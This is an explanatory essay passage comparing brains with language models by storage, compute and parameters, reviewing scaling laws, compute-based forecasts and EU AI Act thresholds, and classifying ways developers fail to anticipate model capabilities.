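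The brain's estimated storage is about 750 to 1,300 times GPT-3's and nearly 50 times Kimi K3's. A parameter seems to store roughly as much as a synapse. However, the table's figures for the models are extrapolations. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, and most of the facts in GPT-3's training data cannot have appeared 1,000 times. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, mixing seven parts of useless text with one part of useful text cut the useful storage by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times.

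The brain's row is even less certain, because 4.7 bits measures how many states a synapse can take, not how much information the brain has stored in it. The equivalent for a parameter is the 16 bits a computer usually sets aside for it during training, and the models in the random-string experiment used less than a quarter of those. If the brain used its synapses no more fully, it would store about one bit in each. The 4.7 bits could also be too low. A language model's wiring is a regular grid that its designers fix in advance, whereas a brain can grow and remove synapses, so it may also store information in which neurons connect. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that recording which terminals of which neurons meet would take 9 to 14 bytes per synapse, at least 15 times the 4.7 bits. However, genes and chance must determine much of that wiring, and nobody knows how much of it holds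 anything learned.

Even perfect figures for storage would not measure ability. A few large hard disks can hold 59 terabytes but cannot process the data. A model filled to its storage limit with random strings has no useful skill. Rules often take less space than the facts they replace. A table of all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers would take about 9 million bits, but the method that children learn at school fits on a page.

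Morris and colleagues saw something like this when they trained models on ordinary text. A model memorised the text until it reached its capacity. With more text than that, it memorised less and learned general patterns, and its predictions of new text improved. With enough training text, a model could complete passages from that text no more often than passages it had never seen. Some of what makes a language model useful therefore appears only once its training data exceeds its capacity, so more capacity is not always better. The Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* gives another reason not to judge competence by size: a bee performs complex tasks with a tiny fraction of a person's neurons.

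### Operations per second

A brain or a model can also do more work with the same connections by using them more often. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, estimated how many operations per second would be enough to perform any mental task that a brain can, counting each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers as one operation. He published the estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report he wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

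His main estimate starts from signals between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he assumes that a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about one operation, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. The result is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He then estimates the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires. At 100 to a million operations per second for each of 10¹¹ neurons, this also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thinks that learning probably fits within the same range and that slower chemical signals add little.

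Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, he compares making this estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a better engineer might need far fewer. He also warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

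His other methods show how wide the uncertainty is. One starts with the computation a program needs to do the work of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and scales it up to the whole brain. This gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second using an old estimate that counts only edge and motion detection, and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ using modern neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells.

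A language model's computation is easier to work out. For each token, every active parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. GPT-3 therefore needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token and Kimi K3 about 2.1 × 10¹¹, leaving aside some extra work in attention. At ten tokens per second, which is faster than people talk, GPT-3 performs 3.5 × 10¹² operations per second, about a third of Carlsmith's lowest figure and a few hundred times less than his central one. GPT-3 can run much faster when reading a prompt, because it processes all the prompt's tokens together. If its hardware reads a full prompt of 2,048 tokens in one second, it performs 7 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to Carlsmith's central estimate.

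By this measure, GPT-3 is much closer to the brain than its number of connections suggests. At ten tokens per second, it uses each parameter ten times a second, while Carlsmith estimates that the average synapse passes on at most one spike a second, and perhaps only one every ten seconds. GPT-3 has 570 times fewer connections than a brain with 100 trillion synapses, but its total number of connection uses per second is only about 6 to 60 times lower. Faster hardware would close this remaining gap without adding parameters.

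Carlsmith's figures also show that the computation needed to imitate a neuron can be a misleading measure of the useful work it does. He notes that if a computer had to run a network like that of Beniaguev and colleagues for every neuron, the brain as a whole might need 10²¹ operations per second, or 10¹⁰ for each neuron. He also describes an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. At ten pictures per second, roughly the human pace, it too needs 10¹⁰ operations per second. By this measure, a program that recognises a thousand kinds of object would be equivalent to one neuron. Either the neuron does an astonishing amount of useful work or, more plausibly, most of the computation needed to copy it reproduces detail that the brain's abilities do not depend on.

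### What a child hears and what a model reads

In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton argued that language models may have a better way of learning than the brain, because they store more knowledge in fewer connections. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, he said, and the language models of the time had a trillion at most, yet GPT-4 had hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. The models learn by backpropagation, a procedure that calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the loss. Hinton had helped to popularize it in the 1980s and had long assumed that the brain's own method was superior.

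GPT-4 may know more than a person because it has read more. A child who hears 10 million words a year, which is near the upper end of the usual estimates, has heard 100 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, or around 225 billion words, which is over 2,000 times as many. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion training tokens come to more than 100,000 times as many. No child could read that much, so nobody knows what a human brain would retain from it. It is still impressive that a child learns to speak fluently from a tiny fraction of the language used in a modern training run.

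Children also get information from sources other than words. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carried just one bit per second, both eyes together would deliver around 130 trillion bits in the waking hours of the first four years, while GPT-3's training tokens amount to less than 5 trillion bits. But most of the bits from the eyes repeat earlier ones, because one glance at a room is much like the next. Children born blind also learn to talk, so sight is unlikely to account for most of the difference.

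The reply therefore seems right about the learning rule. Hinton's comparison shows that models store more knowledge per connection but children learn far more from each word, and a method can be good at one and poor at the other. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, speculates that there is a trade-off between the two. On his account, the brain is an oversized network that learns from little data, remembers few particulars and generalises well, while language models are small networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, remember a great deal and generalise less well. He proposes testing this by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, and rates the theory "unlikely".

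The experiments on memorising give some reason to think that brains and models learn differently. The models of Morris and colleagues began to generalise when their data no longer fitted into memory. A hundred million words contain perhaps a billion bits, and a brain that can hold 470 trillion bits could store them all hundreds of thousands of times over. Yet children pick up grammar while forgetting nearly every sentence they hear. The brain has much else to store, but a shortage of space hardly explains this.

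Hinton's observation matters for the argument about danger even if he is wrong about the learning rule. A model may contain more knowledge than any person has, with a small fraction of the connections in a human brain. Whether that knowledge came from a better learning rule or from more training data makes little difference to the people affected.

### Are brains and models too different to compare?

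Some researchers reject any comparison of parameters with neurons or synapses. Artificial networks go back to a 1943 paper in which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logical switches that are either on or off. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the science historian Matthew Cobb calls that framework "complete rubbish", because nervous systems are not wired that way. His example is a neuron in a maggot that signals when the body has stretched too far. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires faster the further the maggot stretches, so its firing rate shows the amount of stretch and not just a yes or no.

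The example counts more against McCulloch and Pitts's model than against current ones. A modern unit produces a number, which can represent a firing rate, instead of only switching on or off. A stronger objection in the same article concerns neuromodulators, chemicals that spread through whole regions of the brain and change how neurons there respond over seconds to minutes. The neurobiologist Mac Shine says he would have no idea where to put them in an artificial network. If a synapse's effect depends on the chemicals around it, a single number cannot describe that synapse. Brains also keep changing their connections throughout life, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training.

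Other researchers in the article are less dismissive. Jenelle Feather, a computational neuroscientist, says that today's networks resemble parts of a real brain more closely than any earlier model did, and the language researcher Ev Fedorenko has found similarities in how the two process sentences. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that brains and artificial networks share a basic principle of storing information in the strengths of connections. Parameters and synapses are therefore comparable as stores of information, and the measured bits per connection support this, but the shared principle does not provide a common unit for everything else that a neuron does.

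The counts already undermined the first premise in its original form. Cobb's objection is also a reason not to raise the threshold to 100 trillion parameters, because that would match only one of the brain's many properties. But the objection gives no reason to think that models must be less able than people. Systems built differently can do the same job, as brick and steel bridges can carry the same traffic, and the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes AI research as discovering new routes to intelligence rather than re-creating human biology.

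A weaker version of the premise still holds. If Carlsmith is roughly right, computers that already run large models perform enough operations per second to do what a brain does, but they may lack the right software. Developers try to produce that software through training, and a network with more parameters gives training more values to adjust. Only tests on the models themselves can show whether more parameters also make them more capable.

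## Whether the number of parameters predicts what a model can do

The argument's second premise is that a very large model trained on broad data will be able to do a wide range of tasks. Researchers have thoroughly tested a narrower version of this claim. They train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record each model's loss, and look for a formula that relates loss to model size and amount of text.

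### The scaling law

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ,

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that come out of the fit.

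E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. It is above zero because even an ideal predictor can't always be certain of the next word. A/Nᵃ is the loss added by limited size, since a network with N parameters would fall short of the ideal even after perfect training. B/Dᵇ is the loss added by training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. Hoffmann and colleagues published E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

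With these exponents, doubling the parameters cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling the tokens cuts the training penalty by 18%. Neither change affects the other penalty, so a huge model trained on too little text will still predict badly. The loss falls smoothly past 86 billion parameters, roughly the brain's neuron count. It drops by about 0.021 between 43 and 86 billion parameters, and by another 0.016 between 86 and 172 billion.

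### How to split a training budget

Developers usually know in advance how much computing they can use, and they have to divide it between a bigger model and more text. A prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training adds about four more, so the total training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If C is fixed, a developer who doubles the number of parameters has to halve the number of tokens.

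Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the first influential answer to how developers should divide computation between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27, where C is the total computation used in training. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computation should build a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, as did other companies with later large models.

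Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 when the compute budget grows tenfold. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Within a budget, the smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they were trained on too little text. The loss was lowest at a size in between, and that size increased steadily with the budget. The formula gives a similar answer. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimising the loss gives a best size proportional to C to the power b/(a + b), which is 0.45 with the published exponents.

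The two teams disagreed mainly because Kaplan and colleagues drew their conclusions from small models, of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that Kaplan's team didn't count the parameters in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The table is a negligible part of GPT-3 but can be most of a tiny model. Leaving it out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best size seems to grow faster with the computing budget. When Pearce and Song applied Hoffmann's formula without the table's parameters, using only model sizes in Kaplan's range, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 instead of about 0.5.

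Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected it one step at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84. It fell to 0.71 when they counted the computation in the model's last layer, and to 0.60 when they shortened the warm-up, an opening phase in which training adjusts the parameters only slightly. Kaplan's warm-up was the same length for every model and took up most or all of the smallest models' useful training time. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size lowered the exponent to 0.50.

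Hoffmann's team had instead blamed the schedule by which Kaplan's team reduced the size of the adjustments during training. Porian and colleagues found that correcting this schedule changed little, so that explanation was wrong, although the recommendation from Hoffmann's team held up.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. To test their formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on a similar compute budget, but with a quarter of the parameters and almost five times as much text.

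| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty (406.4/N^0.34) | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Training penalty (410.7/D^0.28) | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises its loss by 0.03, but its additional training text lowers it by 0.09. The net difference showed in tests, even though it seems tiny. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters on most tests of common sense.

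The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because DeepMind had also improved its training method between the two models. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a chart, and found that the published constants fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants give losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so the smaller model still has the lower loss, though by a narrower margin. They also imply that a model trained on only 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters to match Chinchilla.

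The formula includes N and D but not what the training text contains. GPT-3 was trained on as many tokens as Gopher, and the published constants predict a loss only 0.01 higher, yet it scored 43.9% on MMLU, 16 points below Gopher. The choice of text was probably a large part of the difference. The constants were fitted to DeepMind's data and may not suit GPT-3, which was trained on different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. If the data differ, the model with the lower loss may not be more capable.

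Adding the two penalties no longer gives the best formula available. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) found that the sum fitted their own models with about three times the error of a formula in which the larger penalty dominates. Using models of up to 271 million parameters, they predicted the loss of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. Loss is therefore quite predictable over modest jumps in scale, at least when one team controls the data and the training. In their formula too, extra parameters hardly help a model trained on too little text.

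### What developers do now

Hoffmann's results led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. The team's main estimate was that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as GPT-3 was.

That rule is now mostly of historical interest. Huang and colleagues collected the sizes and training token counts of 257 models. Dense models with fewer than 1 billion parameters were trained on a median of about 6,800 tokens per parameter. The median was 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters, and even those with 10 to 100 billion had a median of 210. Mixture-of-experts models had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter.

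Developers go far past 20 because the rule minimises only the cost of training. A company pays for training once, but it pays to run the model every time someone uses it, and that cost rises with the number of active parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as deliberate overtraining to get a small model that is cheap to run. Developers can now choose a small size for commercial reasons and make up for it with more text, so an outsider can infer less about a model's ability from its size than in 2020.

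### More ability from fewer parameters

Comparing GPT-3's MMLU score with the scores of much smaller models in the technical report on Qwen3, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, shows how much the link between size and ability has weakened. The compute figures below are calculated as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the 36 trillion training tokens that Alibaba reports for the Qwen3 family.

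| Model | Parameters | Training compute | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 43.9% |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 0.6 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 4 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 73.0% |

The smallest Qwen3 model scores higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with about 1/290 of the parameters and less than half the training compute. Guessing gives 25%, so the difference is real, but it may be smaller than it looks because the MMLU questions have been public since 2020 and some may be in the newer models' training text.

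Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this trend in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They trained small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and used them to estimate how test scores rise with size when the training method stays the same. This let them estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match any other model's score. They call this number the other model's "effective" size, and divide it by the model's real size to get its capability density. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

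"Densing Law of LLMs" measures the density (capability per parameter) of 29 open models released since 2023, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density available doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched one with 7 billion released four months earlier.

A doubling every 3.3 months can't last. After five years at that rate, the abilities of a 175-billion-parameter model would fit into about 600,000 parameters, which could store only a few hundred kilobytes. The estimate also depends on extrapolating from reference models far smaller than most of the models Xiao and colleagues measured, and on popular tests that developers have a strong incentive to train for. They warn that the rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models.

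Knowledge of rare facts doesn't follow the density trend. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li tested 100 open models with known release dates on obscure questions, such as the founding year of a little-known institution, and found that the number of parameters still predicted accuracy. If facts had become as compressible as the density trend implies, accuracy at a given size should have risen by 0.0129 a month. It rose by 0.0013, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

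Li's explanation is that better training can compress a method for solving equations, but not the year a museum opened. The second premise is therefore fairly accurate for the breadth of a model's knowledge, but much less accurate for reasoning and programming, where a recent small model can outperform an older one many times its size.

### Gains that leave the size unchanged

A model can also improve greatly without gaining parameters. After the initial training on text, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a model with 671 billion parameters further using only reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.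 During this training, the model began to write much longer chains of reasoning before answering.

How much this later training adds depends on the task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models that had received only their initial training with the best models other developers had made from ones with similar training compute. The models with only initial training were close to the best on a broad test of academic knowledge, but far behind on hard mathematics and on following detailed instructions.

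Users can also spend more computing on each question. The simplest way is to let the model try several times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it solves it at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 tries. A model with 20 times as many active parameters could make only one try with the same compute, so it would have to succeed 64% of the time to do as well. This calculation applies to a single problem, not to an average over many. If the smaller model solves half of a set of problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 5%, but with 20 tries at each problem it will solve only 44% of the set.

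Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, used this spread in difficulty to calculate which models a developer should train if users will sample many answers. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. When they trained such models, these did better than models that followed the older rule. However, none of their models had more than about 900 million parameters, and the tasks were simple. Repeated tries also help only when someone can recognise the correct answer, which is much easier for a computer program that can be tested than for medical advice.

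The gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning matter more to the argument about danger than any threshold in size. A developer who tests a model just after its initial training, or allows it only one short answer per question, can underestimate what the same model will do when someone else trains it further or lets it reason for longer.

### Forecasting from the size of the brain

People used the brain to predict when capable AI would arrive long before anyone had a scaling law. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match a human retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he put the whole brain at roughly 100 trillion instructions per second, and expected computers powerful enough for humanlike robots in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was about right, since one graphics card for video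 games can now perform around 100 trillion simple operations per second. But he didn't count the computation needed to train a model to run on that hardware.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation such training would take in a 2020 report known as "biological anchors". She began with Carlsmith's central estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Her simplest anchor counts the operations a brain performs while growing up as its training. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the total is around 10²⁴ operations. GPT-3's training took 3 × 10²³, about a third of that, and GPT-3 was nowhere near an adult's ability. Cotra gave this anchor little weight.

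Cotra put more weight on anchors that combine the brain with findings from training neural networks. These assume a network that does somewhat more computation per second than the brain, and use scaling results to estimate how many examples it needs. The result depends heavily on how long each example takes. A network learning to predict the next word gets feedback at once, but one learning to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for months. The largest estimate comes from an anchor based on evolution. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* explains that this anchor adds up the computation done by all animals since the first ones with neurons. Cotra's total was about 10⁴¹ operations.

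She combined the anchors into a weighted range of the number of operations training might require. To turn that range into a date, she projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Her forecast is the year when the largest affordable training run first meets that requirement, with a central estimate of around 2050.

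Scott Alexander reviewed the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He credits Cotra with seeing that larger training runs would keep producing more capable models, and with predicting the AI boom. But he considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, and notes that Cotra had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022. He traces much of the error to the last step, citing an analysis that found she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

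Because growth compounds, such a mistake can move the predicted date by years. Suppose that human-level AI needed 10³⁰ operations to train, about three million times as many as GPT-3. Developers would reach that amount in about 11 years if effective compute grew fourfold a year, but in six and a half if it grew tenfold.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is too generous to the report. It says that estimating how much compute human-level AI needs was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It adds that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

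The critic has the better case about the brain. Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations, a range so wide that the weights she chose affected the date more than any measurement of neurons or synapses did. Her projection that training compute would keep growing, and abilities with it, was successful, but it didn't depend on counting brain cells. Even from a perfect record of growth in compute, Cotra could not have learned how much would be enough, so Alexander's explanation covers only half of the problem.

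### Size and compute in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses size and compute to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which need the closest supervision. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption.

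The European Commission can also put a model into the category when it falls below the threshold. An annex lists what the Commission should consider, starting with the number of parameters. The list also includes the amount and quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users. The Act's preamble also treats a model with at least a billion parameters and broad training as general enough to count as a general-purpose model. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing them.

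Ranking models by parameters can give a different order from ranking them by training compute. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, but only 32 billion are active for any one token, so its initial training on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters and would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. GPT-3's training took about a thirtieth of the threshold.

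Compute has practical advantages for a regulator. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model, and they need the estimate anyway to plan their budget. Compute also depends on both the model's size and the amount of training data, so a developer can't avoid a compute threshold by training a smaller model for longer.

Zhang and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that ability rises with training compute. They collected results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 and estimated, for each level of initial training compute, the score that only the top 2% exceed. They fitted this limit to older models and checked it against newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the limit was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. The limit rose consistently with compute, even though individual models that had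 only been through initial training often scored worse than others that had used less compute.

The same study contains the strongest evidence against a fixed threshold. On hard mathematics, the limit for a given amount of compute kept rising with each generation. A threshold chosen in 2024 will therefore let through models with steadily better mathematical reasoning, though it will still work fairly well for abilities that behave like the other four tests. Nobody has shown which of these patterns the most dangerous abilities follow. Planning a cyberattack is plausibly closer to mathematics, whereas recalling an obscure laboratory technique may be closer to knowledge of rare facts, which still depends on model size.

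The Act partly addresses this. Its measure of training compute includes compute used to improve the model before release, such as for reinforcement learning and generating artificial training data. It excludes the compute users later use for longer reasoning or repeated attempts, which no developer can report in advance. The Commission may change the threshold as technology develops, and it can use test results to include a capable model that falls below the threshold, but the regulator has to know what to test for.

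## What makes a capability unanticipated

Regulators and developers can only test for abilities that someone has thought of. The argument's third premise is that designers cannot anticipate some abilities of large models, but people use "anticipate" in different ways. A *capability* is a kind of task that a model can do reliably when it is prompted properly and given the right tools, so a model can have a capability that nobody has yet seen. Its developers may have failed to anticipate it in four ways.

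- An ability is *untargeted* if the developers did not train for it on purpose.
- It is *unpredicted* if they did not expect it before training.
- It is *undetected* if they did not find it in testing before release.
- It has an *unrecognised use* if they knew about the ability but did not see what people could do with it.

Each of these can be true without the others. For example, a general-purpose model's ability to translate French is only untargeted. Developers rarely train the model specifically for this, but they now expect the ability, test for it, and know what people will use it for.

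Codex, a model that OpenAI trained on computer code, had an ability that was unanticipated only in the sense that researchers had not predicted it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave it 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. The researchers were surprised at how much the extra attempts helped, although OpenAI wanted a model that could program, found this result in its own tests and knew what programs are for.

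Two invented cases show the remaining possibilities. A company trains a model for mathematics and expects it to do well, but the test doesn't let it write out its working, so the model fails and the company doesn't detect the ability. Another company builds a model to sort holiday photographs by place and tests it thoroughly, but never considers that a stalker could use it to find out where someone lives.

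An untargeted ability does not by itself support the third premise, because developers can foresee many things that they did not aim for.

### Abilities that nobody aimed for

Designers don't specifically target most of a language model's abilities, because training strengthens whatever helps the model predict text. Knowing some geography helps it predict the word after "The capital of Peru is", and knowing some cooking helps it predict the next line of a recipe.

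Developers choose the training text, but nobody has read all of it. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,000 years to read as much text as GPT-3 processed in training, and more than 250,000 years for Kimi K2. Developers can search the text for particular words and filter out whole categories of page, but they can't list everything a model could learn from it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, therefore describes a new model's abilities as "discovered, not designed".

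GPT-3's ability to program is an example of an unanticipated capability. When OpenAI's researchers first examined the model, they found that it could write simple programs from a short description in English, although they had not explicitly trained it to do this. Web pages about programming often put code next to an explanation of what the code does, so a model can predict the code better if it can use the explanation.

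GPT-3's ability to write code, which OpenAI had not aimed for, was rudimentary. Chen and colleagues found that GPT models without special training on code solved almost none of the 164 programming problems. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, solved about 11%, and 8% of its training data was code from GitHub. Codex did better still because OpenAI trained it on 159 gigabytes of code. GPT-3's ability encouraged OpenAI to build Codex, but OpenAI had to train a model specifically on code to get one that could program usefully.

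The same thing happens with images. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million images paired with text from the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the training program takes 32,768 images and their captions at a time, which makes more than a billion possible pairs, and adjusts the parameters so that each image matches its own caption better than the others. Early in development, the researchers noticed that CLIP was beginning to read text inside pictures. They also noticed that it could recognise many places.

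Both abilities help a model match captions to photographs. If a photograph shows a shop sign and the caption contains the shop's name, a model that can read the sign will find the right pair more easily. A model that can tell Lisbon from Naples will do better at matching captions to holiday photographs.

CLIP's ability to read text was uneven. It recognised 90% of single words cropped from photographs but only 51% of house numbers photographed from the street. On handwritten digits it scored 88%, below the 92.5% scored by a very simple classifier trained on the task. To test whether CLIP could locate photographs, the researchers used it to match each one to the most similar of a million photographs with known locations, and took that photograph's location as the guess. The guess was within 25 kilometres for 33% of photographs and within 2,500 kilometres for 79%. This beat PlaNet, an earlier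 system built for the purpose, but not the best systems of the time.

CLIP's researchers did not target its ability to read or to recognize places, and they probably did not predict either ability, since they "noticed" them. But they detected both during development, measured them, published the results, and built a new test for place recognition.

### Abilities that testing missed

An ability that developers overlook before release matters more for safety, because people are already using the model when someone finds it. The best-known example is step-by-step prompting. Early in 2022, researchers at Google showed that large models solved more reasoning problems when the prompt included worked examples with written-out reasoning. A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that adding a single sentence to the prompt could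 produce much of the same improvement.

"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" added "Let's think step by step" after each question in two sets of arithmetic word problems, MultiArith and the harder GSM8K. The model wrote out its reasoning, then was given the question and that reasoning and asked for the final answer.

| Model | Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Question only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
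| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| PaLM (Google) | Question only | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| PaLM (Google) | "Let's think step by step" | 66.1% | 43.0% |

The parameters were the same under both prompts. OpenAI was already offering customers text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, so any of them could have obtained the higher scores. But a tester who asked only plain questions would have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic.

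The sentence probably helps because each step the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one. It can then build on an intermediate result instead of doing the whole calculation at once. This explanation also fits Kojima and colleagues' finding that the sentence did not help with easy one-step sums or common-sense questions.

Small changes in wording can also hide an ability. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the model scored 12.8% without the sentence and 91.4% with it. Rewording the request for an answer raised the score without the sentence to 53.8%, about what guessing would give, so much of the original gap had nothing to do with reasoning.

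*Elicitation* means finding the prompts, tools or further training that bring out what a model can do. Because it is never complete, it is hard to show by testing that a model lacks an ability. Tests on smaller models can also miss what a technique will do for larger ones. Google's researchers found that worked reasoning began to help the company's LaMDA models with word problems only at 68 billion parameters, so anyone who tried the technique on much smaller models would have dismissed it.

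People outside the company often make such discoveries. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes a March 2023 demonstration in which the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave a GPT model a short program to calculate the 83rd number in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The model had no tool for running code, but it produced the right number. When Millière asked for the number directly, the model answered incorrectly. Other researchers confirmed that such models can follow a program's instructions themselves, though they fail when the calculation is too complex.

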